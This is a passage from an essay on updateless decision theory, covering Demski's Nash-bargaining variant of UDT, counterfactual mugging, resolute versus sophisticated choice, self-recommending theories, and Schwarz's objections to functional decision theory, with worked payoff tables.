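Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that one could treat the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a negotiation over the policy, instead of adding up their payoffs. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turns this into a definite rule. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, in which, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, each party first works out how well it could do without a deal. Demski sets this fallback at what the hypothesis would get from an updating agent's policy, π<sub>*b*</sub>. The agent then picks the policy with the largest product of gains over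 the fallback:

$$\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \prod_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid H_i, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid H_i, \pi_b]\Big)$$

(A commenter notices that two losses multiplied together also give a positive number, so one has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below its fallback.)

In Demski's own example with nosy values, there is nothing to bargain over. Making what people value gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90, and every extra rainbow comes at the expense of puppies. The agent therefore does what an updating agent would, which at least prevents the catastrophe. To see a bargain succeed, suppose that the system could make 200 rainbows or 150 puppies in the rainbow world, and 300 rainbows or 100 puppies in the puppy world. Each hypothesis counts both worlds:

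| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Always make rainbows | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 250 | 125 |
| Make the other thing | 300 | 150 | 225 |

A UDT agent with even odds always makes rainbows. Under the bargaining rule, the agent makes each thing in the world where it does better, and both hypotheses end up 50% above their fallback. An ordinary UDT agent would choose the same policy if its prior gave rainbows a probability between 25% and about 43%, so Demski describes his rule as replacing the agent's honest prior with a fair one.

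He defends the rule to cousin_it by saying that people know it is better by their true values, whatever those are. In the table above, this is true compared with an updating agent but not compared with UDT, which would have given people who value rainbows 500 instead of 300. The rule protects people against being ignored, at an expected loss of 25 under the honest prior.

The proposal has a gap in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are separate parties, tails loses $100 by any deal in which it pays, and heads has nothing to offer in return, so the agent refuses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, each side gains $9,900, so the agent pays. Bargaining between branches thus leads to the narrower position that Leong's argument did not refute, that an agent should consider other branches only when its own branch gains from doing so. The agent does pay Nesov's Omega if a single party,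 "Omega has tossed a fair coin", covers both results, since that party expects to gain $4,950. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on how one divides the prior into parties. Demski suggests weighting each party by its probability to make the division matter less, but tails still loses by paying, whatever its weight.

His earlier essay has a calculation that seems to fill the gap. Omega will ask five times about one coin, and the agent has $500. If one maximizes the product of what the two branches end up with, the agent should pay twice:

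| Payments | Heads branch | Tails branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This calculation supports the feeling that one should pay Omega for a while and then stop. But it assumes a fallback of $0 in each branch, as though the tails branch would lose its $500 if there were no deal. That branch keeps its $500 by refusing, and with a fallback of $500 it would never agree to pay. An ordinary UDT agent with logarithmic utility in wealth would also pay exactly twice, since maximizing the average logarithm is the same as maximizing the product. The calculation may therefore reflect a fear of going broke more than fairness between branches.

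The rule does not help with Lizard World, because the lizards reward the updating policy, which is already the agent's fallback. Paying Omega would raise the value on Earth by $4,950 and lower it in Lizard World by *R*. The rule guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than it would with an updating agent, so the agent refuses to pay, however improbable Lizard World is. It also refused under plain UDT. With a broad prior, the agent may gain little beyond this guarantee.

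Demski acknowledges a related weakness. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, anything that helps one harms the other, and anything that leaves both alone makes the product zero. An improvement for every other hypothesis then scores the same as the fallback. He expects such pairs to be common when a system learns its hypotheses from data. As a remedy, he suggests requiring a good deal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough to include human values with very high probability. The coalition could leave out the lizards, but someone would have to trust some prior to decide that they don't belong.

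## Whether to accept the loss once it is known

An agent that has heard Omega announce tails knows that paying will cost it $100 and bring it nothing. The policy of paying was worth the $4,950 only before the toss. Anyone who thinks the agent should still pay has to explain why it should act on that earlier value now that it knows the result.

### The argument from planning

An agent that knows about the game before the toss can plan for both results. The best plan is to pay after tails, because it has the highest expected value before the toss. A rational agent carries out the plan it was rational to make, unless its wants change or it learns something the plan didn't allow for. The plan already allowed for tails, so seeing tails gives the agent no reason to revise it, and the agent should pay.

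Hardly anyone denies that paying is the best plan for an agent that can be sure of following it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would then carry it out. In the theory of dynamic choice, which deals with decisions spread over time, a naive agent adopts whichever plan looks best and drops it when something else looks better. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose at the end, takes that choice as given, and works backwards to the best plan it would actually follow. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and sticks to it.

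Suppose the agent hears about Nesov's mugging a day early, and Omega predicts perfectly. A lawyer offers to sell the agent a contract for $1,000 that would force it to pay Omega.

| Agent | Before the toss | After tails | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to pay | refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | buys the contract | pays | $3,950 |
| Resolute | plans to pay | pays | $4,950 |

Critics often call updating theories dynamically inconsistent. This is true of a naive agent, which makes a plan and breaks it, but a sophisticated agent only makes plans it will carry out. Without a lawyer to draw up a binding contract, it expects to refuse and does. Critics can still object that it would spend up to $4,950 on such a contract to get what a resolute agent gets for free.

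McClennen's account doesn't always distinguish two senses of resoluteness. The first is an ability to bind oneself without outside help. A sophisticated agent with this ability would use it too, just as it would sign a free binding contract, and would then have no choice left to make after the coin lands tails. Resoluteness conflicts with sophisticated choice only in the second sense, the view that having made a plan is a reason to carry it out even for an agent that could still drop it.

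Gauthier's version of resoluteness also requires less than UDT. He held that an agent should keep to a plan as long as doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, because without the plan he would still be in the desert. The agent in front of a full transparent box should likewise leave the $1,000. But after the coin lands tails, an agent that had never planned to pay Omega would be $100 better off, so Gauthier's test does not require the agent to keep to the plan. The test separates roughly the same cases as Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside problems.

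Moreover, Nesov's agent never made a plan, because it first hears of the game after the toss. The updateless conclusion therefore also requires that a plan the agent would have made binds it as firmly as one it did make. This is harder to believe, because someone who would have promised to help a friend move house, if the friend had asked in time, hasn't promised anything.

### Control over later choices

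In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz rejects the inference that an act is rational because it is part of the best plan. He discusses a two-stage game from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The game begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected one-boxing. Before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

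| Choice and bet | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated CDT agent that is confident the predictor predicted one-boxing knows that it will trust her when it bets. It therefore expects $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking both, so it takes one. Yet taking both boxes and betting against her would have paid $50 more under either prediction. Ahmed objects that causal decision theorists defend two-boxing on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act when one knows that another would have done better. He argues that if this principle is good for single acts, it should also hold for sequences, and that CDT violates it here.

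Schwarz answers that an agent controls only the choice in front of it. If this agent took both boxes, it would still bet afterwards that the predictor was right, and finish with $25. He thinks it should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two strangers who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. The best sequence of acts may therefore be one that no rational agent carries out, even if the agent's desires stay the same and it learns nothing relevant along the way.

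The game shows that a causal evaluation of whole plans can disagree with a causal evaluation of each act. It doesn't show that choosing step by step loses money. If the predictor is reliable, an agent that takes both boxes and bets against her nearly always loses $25. An updateless agent that expects her forecast to match its policy would value the four rows at $125, $75, $25 and −$25, and would choose the same row as Schwarz's agent.

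Schwarz's point about control applies to Omega's offer. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can no longer affect the toss, the prediction or any plan it once made, and can decide only what happens to the $100. A defender of resoluteness can reply that people do keep to their plans, and that anyone who treats her later self as a stranger gives up control she could have had. This is a good reason to form firm intentions in advance, but it doesn't help an agent that formed none or one that finds it can still change its mind.

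### Theories that recommend themselves

Another argument for paying does not rely on any claim about the authority of plans. An updating agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow would, if it could, change itself today into an agent that pays. Its theory therefore implies that it should stop using that theory, and a theory that implies this is flawed.

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it is a permissible choice when used to choose among decision theories. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory are not self-recommending, and he counts this against them. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find that theories that allow for risk aversion undermine themselves under some expectations about which decisions will come up.

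For example, suppose an agent values a gamble at its worst payoff plus the possible improvement times the *square* of its probability. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25 to it, so it prefers a sure $30. Now suppose a coin toss will either give it this choice or simply give it $100. A policy of gambling gives it a 75% chance of $100, worth 0.75² × 100 = $56.25. A policy of taking the sure $30 is worth 30 + 0.25 × 70 = $47.50. Before the toss, the agent therefore prefers the policy of gambling, but it will take the $30 if the choice arrives.

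Pettigrew and colleagues contrast these theories with expected utility theory in the style of Leonard Savage, which doesn't undermine itself in this way. But Savage assumed that acts don't affect the state of the world, so his theory doesn't cover predictors like Omega. Skyrms (1982) and Christopher Meacham (2010) discussed self-recommendation, but no general theorem settles which theories recommend themselves when a predictor responds to how the agent will choose.

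### What a changed agent still refuses

If an agent following theory X would change itself to follow another theory, that other theory is often called "Son of X". In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny points out that such a successor is updateless only about what the original agent had not yet learned. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both change themselves on Monday, and Omega later asks each for $100 because its coin landed tails.

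| What had happened before Monday | CDT's successor | EDT's successor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | pays | pays |
| Omega had made its prediction | refuses | pays |
| The agent had heard that the coin landed tails | refuses | refuses |

A CDT agent values a change only for its effects, and a change on Monday can't affect a prediction made on Sunday. An EDT agent also counts the change as evidence about what Omega predicted. Once either agent knows that the coin landed tails, it expects that committing to pay for that toss would only lose it $100, so it doesn't commit.

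As a result, CDT's successor will cooperate with a twin copied from it on Tuesday but defect against one copied on Sunday, even if both twins reason exactly as it does. By CDT's standards this is correct, since nothing done on Monday could affect the earlier copy. So the argument from self-modification doesn't lead to UDT when it starts from CDT.

An agent that first faces the problem after the coin has landed had no earlier chance to change itself. In Benja Fallenstein's example, Omega says that the toss happened a million years ago and that the opposite result would have made the sky green. Since everyone has always seen a blue sky, it seems that nobody ever had a reason to become someone who pays. Fallenstein at first concluded that one should refuse, but later changed his mind.

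One way to recover the argument is to distinguish knowing the color of the sky from knowing which color costs money. Before Omega explains the offer, an agent might think it equally likely that Omega charges under a blue sky and rewards under a green one, or the reverse. A general policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as it was before the toss. The argument then works for any agent that once didn't know the terms, but an agent that knew both the terms and the result from the start would never have gained by committing to pay.

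### Whether UDT would keep itself

The argument also assumes that updateless theories pass the test that updating theories fail. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a reason to doubt this. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game in which it can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can choose either a program that never pays or an updateless EDT program that works from its owner's prior. Both expect that two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same choice. Nobody can observe or predict what anyone else chooses.

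Alice follows EDT. She thinks there is an even chance that Bob will use the updateless program, and she doesn't regard her own choice of program as evidence about what his side will do. If she used the updateless program, it would pay, because it would treat its payment as evidence that Bob's updateless program, if there is one, pays too. It would calculate

$$0.5 \times 10 - 1 = \$4$$

But Alice is choosing a program, and she learns nothing from her choice about what she will receive. If Bob's side pays half the time, she expects $5 with the program that never pays and $4 with the updateless one, so she picks the one that never pays. If Bob does the same, each gets nothing, whereas two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each.

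The example depends on neither side seeing what the other has chosen. Finnveden notes that if they could, Alice would do much better with the updateless program. He concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help those whose choices were linked to the original agent's choice, rather than act on links of the successor's own.

Finnveden suspects that an updateless EDT agent would have the same reason to replace itself. Deciding today what to do tomorrow is a different decision from the one the agent makes tomorrow, and the two may be linked to different people. Demski replies that such cases can be excluded by assuming that an act has the same links as an earlier step that guarantees it. Finnveden thinks this assumption would probably suffice, but that it is a big one. A human who programs an AI system to do something is probably linked mostly to other humans and evolved species, while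 a superintelligence that decides a thousand years later whether to do it is probably linked mostly to other superintelligences.

Demski accepts that any proof that an agent would keep its decision theory rests on assumptions, so the useful question is when an agent would keep UDT. This weakens the case against updating theories, because agents would keep those in some environments but not in others, and the same may well be true of UDT.

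### Caring about branches that didn't happen

An agent might pay Omega because it cares what happens in the branch where the coin landed heads. It may, for example, believe that this branch is real. If it gives that belief a probability of *c*, follows EDT or FDT, and cares equally about both branches, it pays when 10,000*c* exceeds 100, or *c* is above 1%. It doesn't need to have planned anything or changed itself beforehand, so the argument also applies to an agent that has known from the start that the coin landed tails. An orthodox CDT agent still refuses, because its payment causes nothing in the other branch.

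Concern can also come in degrees. Wei Dai considers an agent that cares less about worlds where it doesn't exist as an observer, though it isn't indifferent to them. He tests this on a mugging with a prize of $101 instead of $10,000. A UDT agent still pays the $100, since the policy is worth 50 cents by its prior. Now give the other branch a weight of *w*, so that the agent pays a cost *C* for a prize *G* when

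$$wG > C$$

At $101, an agent that cares even 1% less about the other branch refuses. At $10,000, it pays unless *w* is 1% or lower. Dai also suggests a utility function that combines an altruistic part, which ignores observations, with a selfish part, which changes with them. He considers these compromises because full updatelessness fits so badly with selfish values.

An agent that keeps partial concern for the other branch still has a reason to change itself, but less is at stake. Suppose an agent cares equally about both branches before the toss and afterwards halves its concern for the one that didn't occur. It will refuse to pay $100 if the prize is below $200. Before the toss, a policy of paying for a $150 prize was worth $25 to it, so it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. It never forgoes more than $50 this way, whereas an agent that stops caring about the other branch forgoes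 $4,950 in Nesov's problem.

Fallenstein gives an example against describing an updating agent, at the far end of this scale, as one that cares only about the branches where it exists and sees what it now sees. An agent wakes in the year 2100 and finds a button that will seriously harm it if it presses. Humanity has either flourished or died out, each with a prior probability of one half. Omega gives the agent the button only if humanity flourished and Omega predicts that the agent will press, or if humanity died out and Omega predicts that it won't. Otherwise the agent wakes without a button. Suppose that a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, the harm from pressing counts as −10, and Omega predicts perfectly.

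| Method of evaluation | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Prior value, counting every branch | 495 | 500 |
| Value after learning that one has the button | 990 | 0 |
| Prior value, counting only branches with the button | 495 | 0 |

Pressing can't save humanity and only changes which future contains an agent with a button, so an updateless agent that counts every branch leaves the button alone. The other two methods favor pressing. Fallenstein finds another fault in treating branches without the agent as worth zero. Suppose Omega will create an agent only if it would press some other button. The agent's choice then depends on whether the resulting world has a utility above or below zero. Adding the same amount to every utility could therefore reverse the choice, which never happens in ordinary expected utility theory.

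But the button works much like the letter in XOR blackmail, and the example has the same limits. A CDT agent can update on having the button and still refuse to press, because it holds the fate of humanity fixed. The case therefore counts against agents that update and also treat their own policy as evidence, but not against updating in general.

Concern for other branches is harder to extend to worlds where mathematics is different. Stastny thinks it makes no sense to care about a world where a digit of pi is different. A participant in *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that setting aside one's observations fits well with modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist, but that it is unclear what picture of reality would support setting aside mathematical facts. Another participant asks whether one could treat recognizing a mathematical fact as just one more experience.

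A commenter on Stastny's post suggests a less direct reason to pay. Someone who knows that the digit is odd may see no point in bargaining with an imaginary person for whom it is even. But she may want to cooperate with somebody who hasn't worked out the digit, and he has a reason to bargain with both her and the imaginary person. She then takes account of the imaginary person's interests because he does. She has this reason to pay only if cooperating with him is worth something to her.

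### Arriving at UDT by elimination

People also come to UDT by rejecting every alternative, and Stastny describes the usual path. They reject CDT because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT because it doesn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Eells's defense makes EDT plausible again, but XOR blackmail may lead them to reject it a second time. TDT seems reasonable, as do agents that have modified themselves in advance. But none of these agents would pay in a mugging over a digit of pi that they knew from the start.

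This last step assumes that refusing is a mistake. Stastny points out that someone who knows the digit can equally say that the world with the prize is impossible and that the way to win is to keep the money. Schwarz would reject the first step, since he thinks taking both boxes is correct. Anyone arguing by elimination also has to examine the remaining theory, UDT, which tells an agent to take the box with the bomb.

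Stastny is more persuaded by the complaint that updating theories depend on a rule for self-locating belief and can lose money with the wrong one. A commenter doubts that anyone can do without such a rule, because an agent that forms beliefs about what its world is like has to consider how likely it was to find itself in each kind of world. A UDT agent can skip this question when it acts, but it still needs some way to set its prior.

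Stastny's four motivations therefore support different amounts of updatelessness:

| Reason for acting updatelessly | Agent that always knew the coin landed tails | Agent that always knew the digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| It changed itself in advance | refuses | refuses |
| It cares about other branches | pays if it thinks the other branch is likely enough to exist | refuses, unless it cares about impossible worlds |
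| It may be the predictor's simulation | pays | unclear |
| It has rejected the other theories | pays | depends on the prior it adopts |

An agent whose only reason for being updateless is that she would have made herself so can be updateless about tomorrow's coin tosses without ignoring anything she has always known. Stastny considers this version relatively unproblematic. He doubts there is a compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts one knew from the start, and his combined arguments probably don't provide one. The simulation argument also has a gap for CDT agents. If an agent wants paper clips, Omega could test its reasoning on a copy that wants staplers, and neither would care about benefiting the other.

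### A good disposition and a rational act

Many philosophers accept that agents disposed to hand over the money do better, but deny that handing it over is rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an influential early statement of CDT in 1978, concluded from Newcomb's problem that if someone predicts behavior well and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls it standard lore that some situations reward irrationality, and Parfit takes the same view of the hitchhiker.

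On this view, becoming a payer and paying are separate acts with separate consequences. Becoming a payer before the toss is worth $4,950, and paying after tails is worth −$100. To conclude that paying is rational because becoming a payer is, one needs a principle such as "if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it". The principle is hard to defend in such a general form. Suppose a billionaire offers $1 million to anyone who sincerely believes that seven is an even number, and a pill will produce the belief. It is rational to take the pill even though the belief itself is irrational. A friend who knew all the facts and wanted only the best for the agent now facing Omega also wouldn't advise it to pay.

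Defenders of FDT can answer that the billionaire rewards a state of mind, while Omega rewards what the agent would do. An agent can't be a reliable payer without paying when Omega asks. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the payment benefit the agent that pays after tails, which is what Parfit, Gibbard and Harper would require.

Schwarz also questions how FDT assigns a higher value to the act it recommends. When Stormy considers blackmailing Donald, FDT favors refusing because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. But in the cases that give refusing its value, Stormy never makes the threat, so Donald never refuses. The value therefore can't come from what would happen if he refused. FDT's calculation has to be based on what would happen if the theory's output were "refuse", which is mathematically impossible if its actual output is "pay".

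Nobody has a good account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. By the usual rules of proof, anything follows from one. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. And if an agent supposes something that contradicts basic arithmetic while remaining certain of arithmetic, its probabilities no longer obey the ordinary rules. Schwarz also asks whether the agent should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If it shouldn't, the theory might sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

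These objections apply to FDT more than to updateless theories in general. Schwarz proposes an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. An agent can compare policies this way without supposing anything about mathematics. It would still refuse to pay a reliable enough blackmailer, and Schwarz would still object to that refusal.

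He adds that the standard theories are supported by more than intuitions about cases. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on what an agent may prefer. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's theorem for CDT can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent under each supposition. Such a theorem would show which preferences a person has to give up to think that agents should pay Omega, though it wouldn't show that they should pay.

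*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that FDT belongs to a separate subject called "commitment theory" rather than competing with CDT and EDT. If an agent has already bound itself, the remaining disagreement is only about words, because the agent will pay whether or not anyone calls the payment rational. But Nesov's agent hasn't bound itself and still has its $100. It has to decide whether to act as though it had made the commitment, and a theory of which commitments are worth making doesn't settle that.

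### Looking for a neutral measure

Defenders of updateless theories often argue that agents who follow them end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Payers are richer on average among all agents that enter the game, but refusers are richer if we count only the agents that have seen tails.

He thinks it reasonable to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to make it do as well as possible over its whole life. The answer depends partly on how the agent's disposition affects which problems it meets. If a life contains ten of Nesov's muggings, each with its own coin, an agent that pays ends up ahead of one that refuses unless all ten coins land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. An engineer who expected such lives would build an agent that pays. But an engineer who expected somebody to punish agents for using FDT would avoid FDT, and one who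 could also choose what the agent wants might build a proud or generous CDT agent instead.

Even if an agent faces ten muggings in its life, a causal decision theorist can say that each payment left it $100 poorer, given what Omega did on the other nine occasions. We can use the engineer's answer to decide what kind of agent to build. But we can use it to decide what that agent should do after tails only if we already accept that a rational agent acts as the best-designed agent would.

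Self-recommendation seems a more neutral test because it judges each theory by that theory's own standard, but it can be too easy to pass. A rule that includes "follow this rule, and rank it above all others" recommends itself whatever else it contains. Failing the test counts against a theory only to the extent that one expects to face the problems in which it fails, and the test gives no reason to prefer one passing theory to another.

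Other comparisons depend on which odds one uses. Averaging over everyone who enters Omega's game uses the odds before the toss, while comparing only the agents that saw tails uses the odds after it. Updating and updateless theorists disagree about which odds should guide the choice, so anyone who picks either comparison as the measure has already taken a side.
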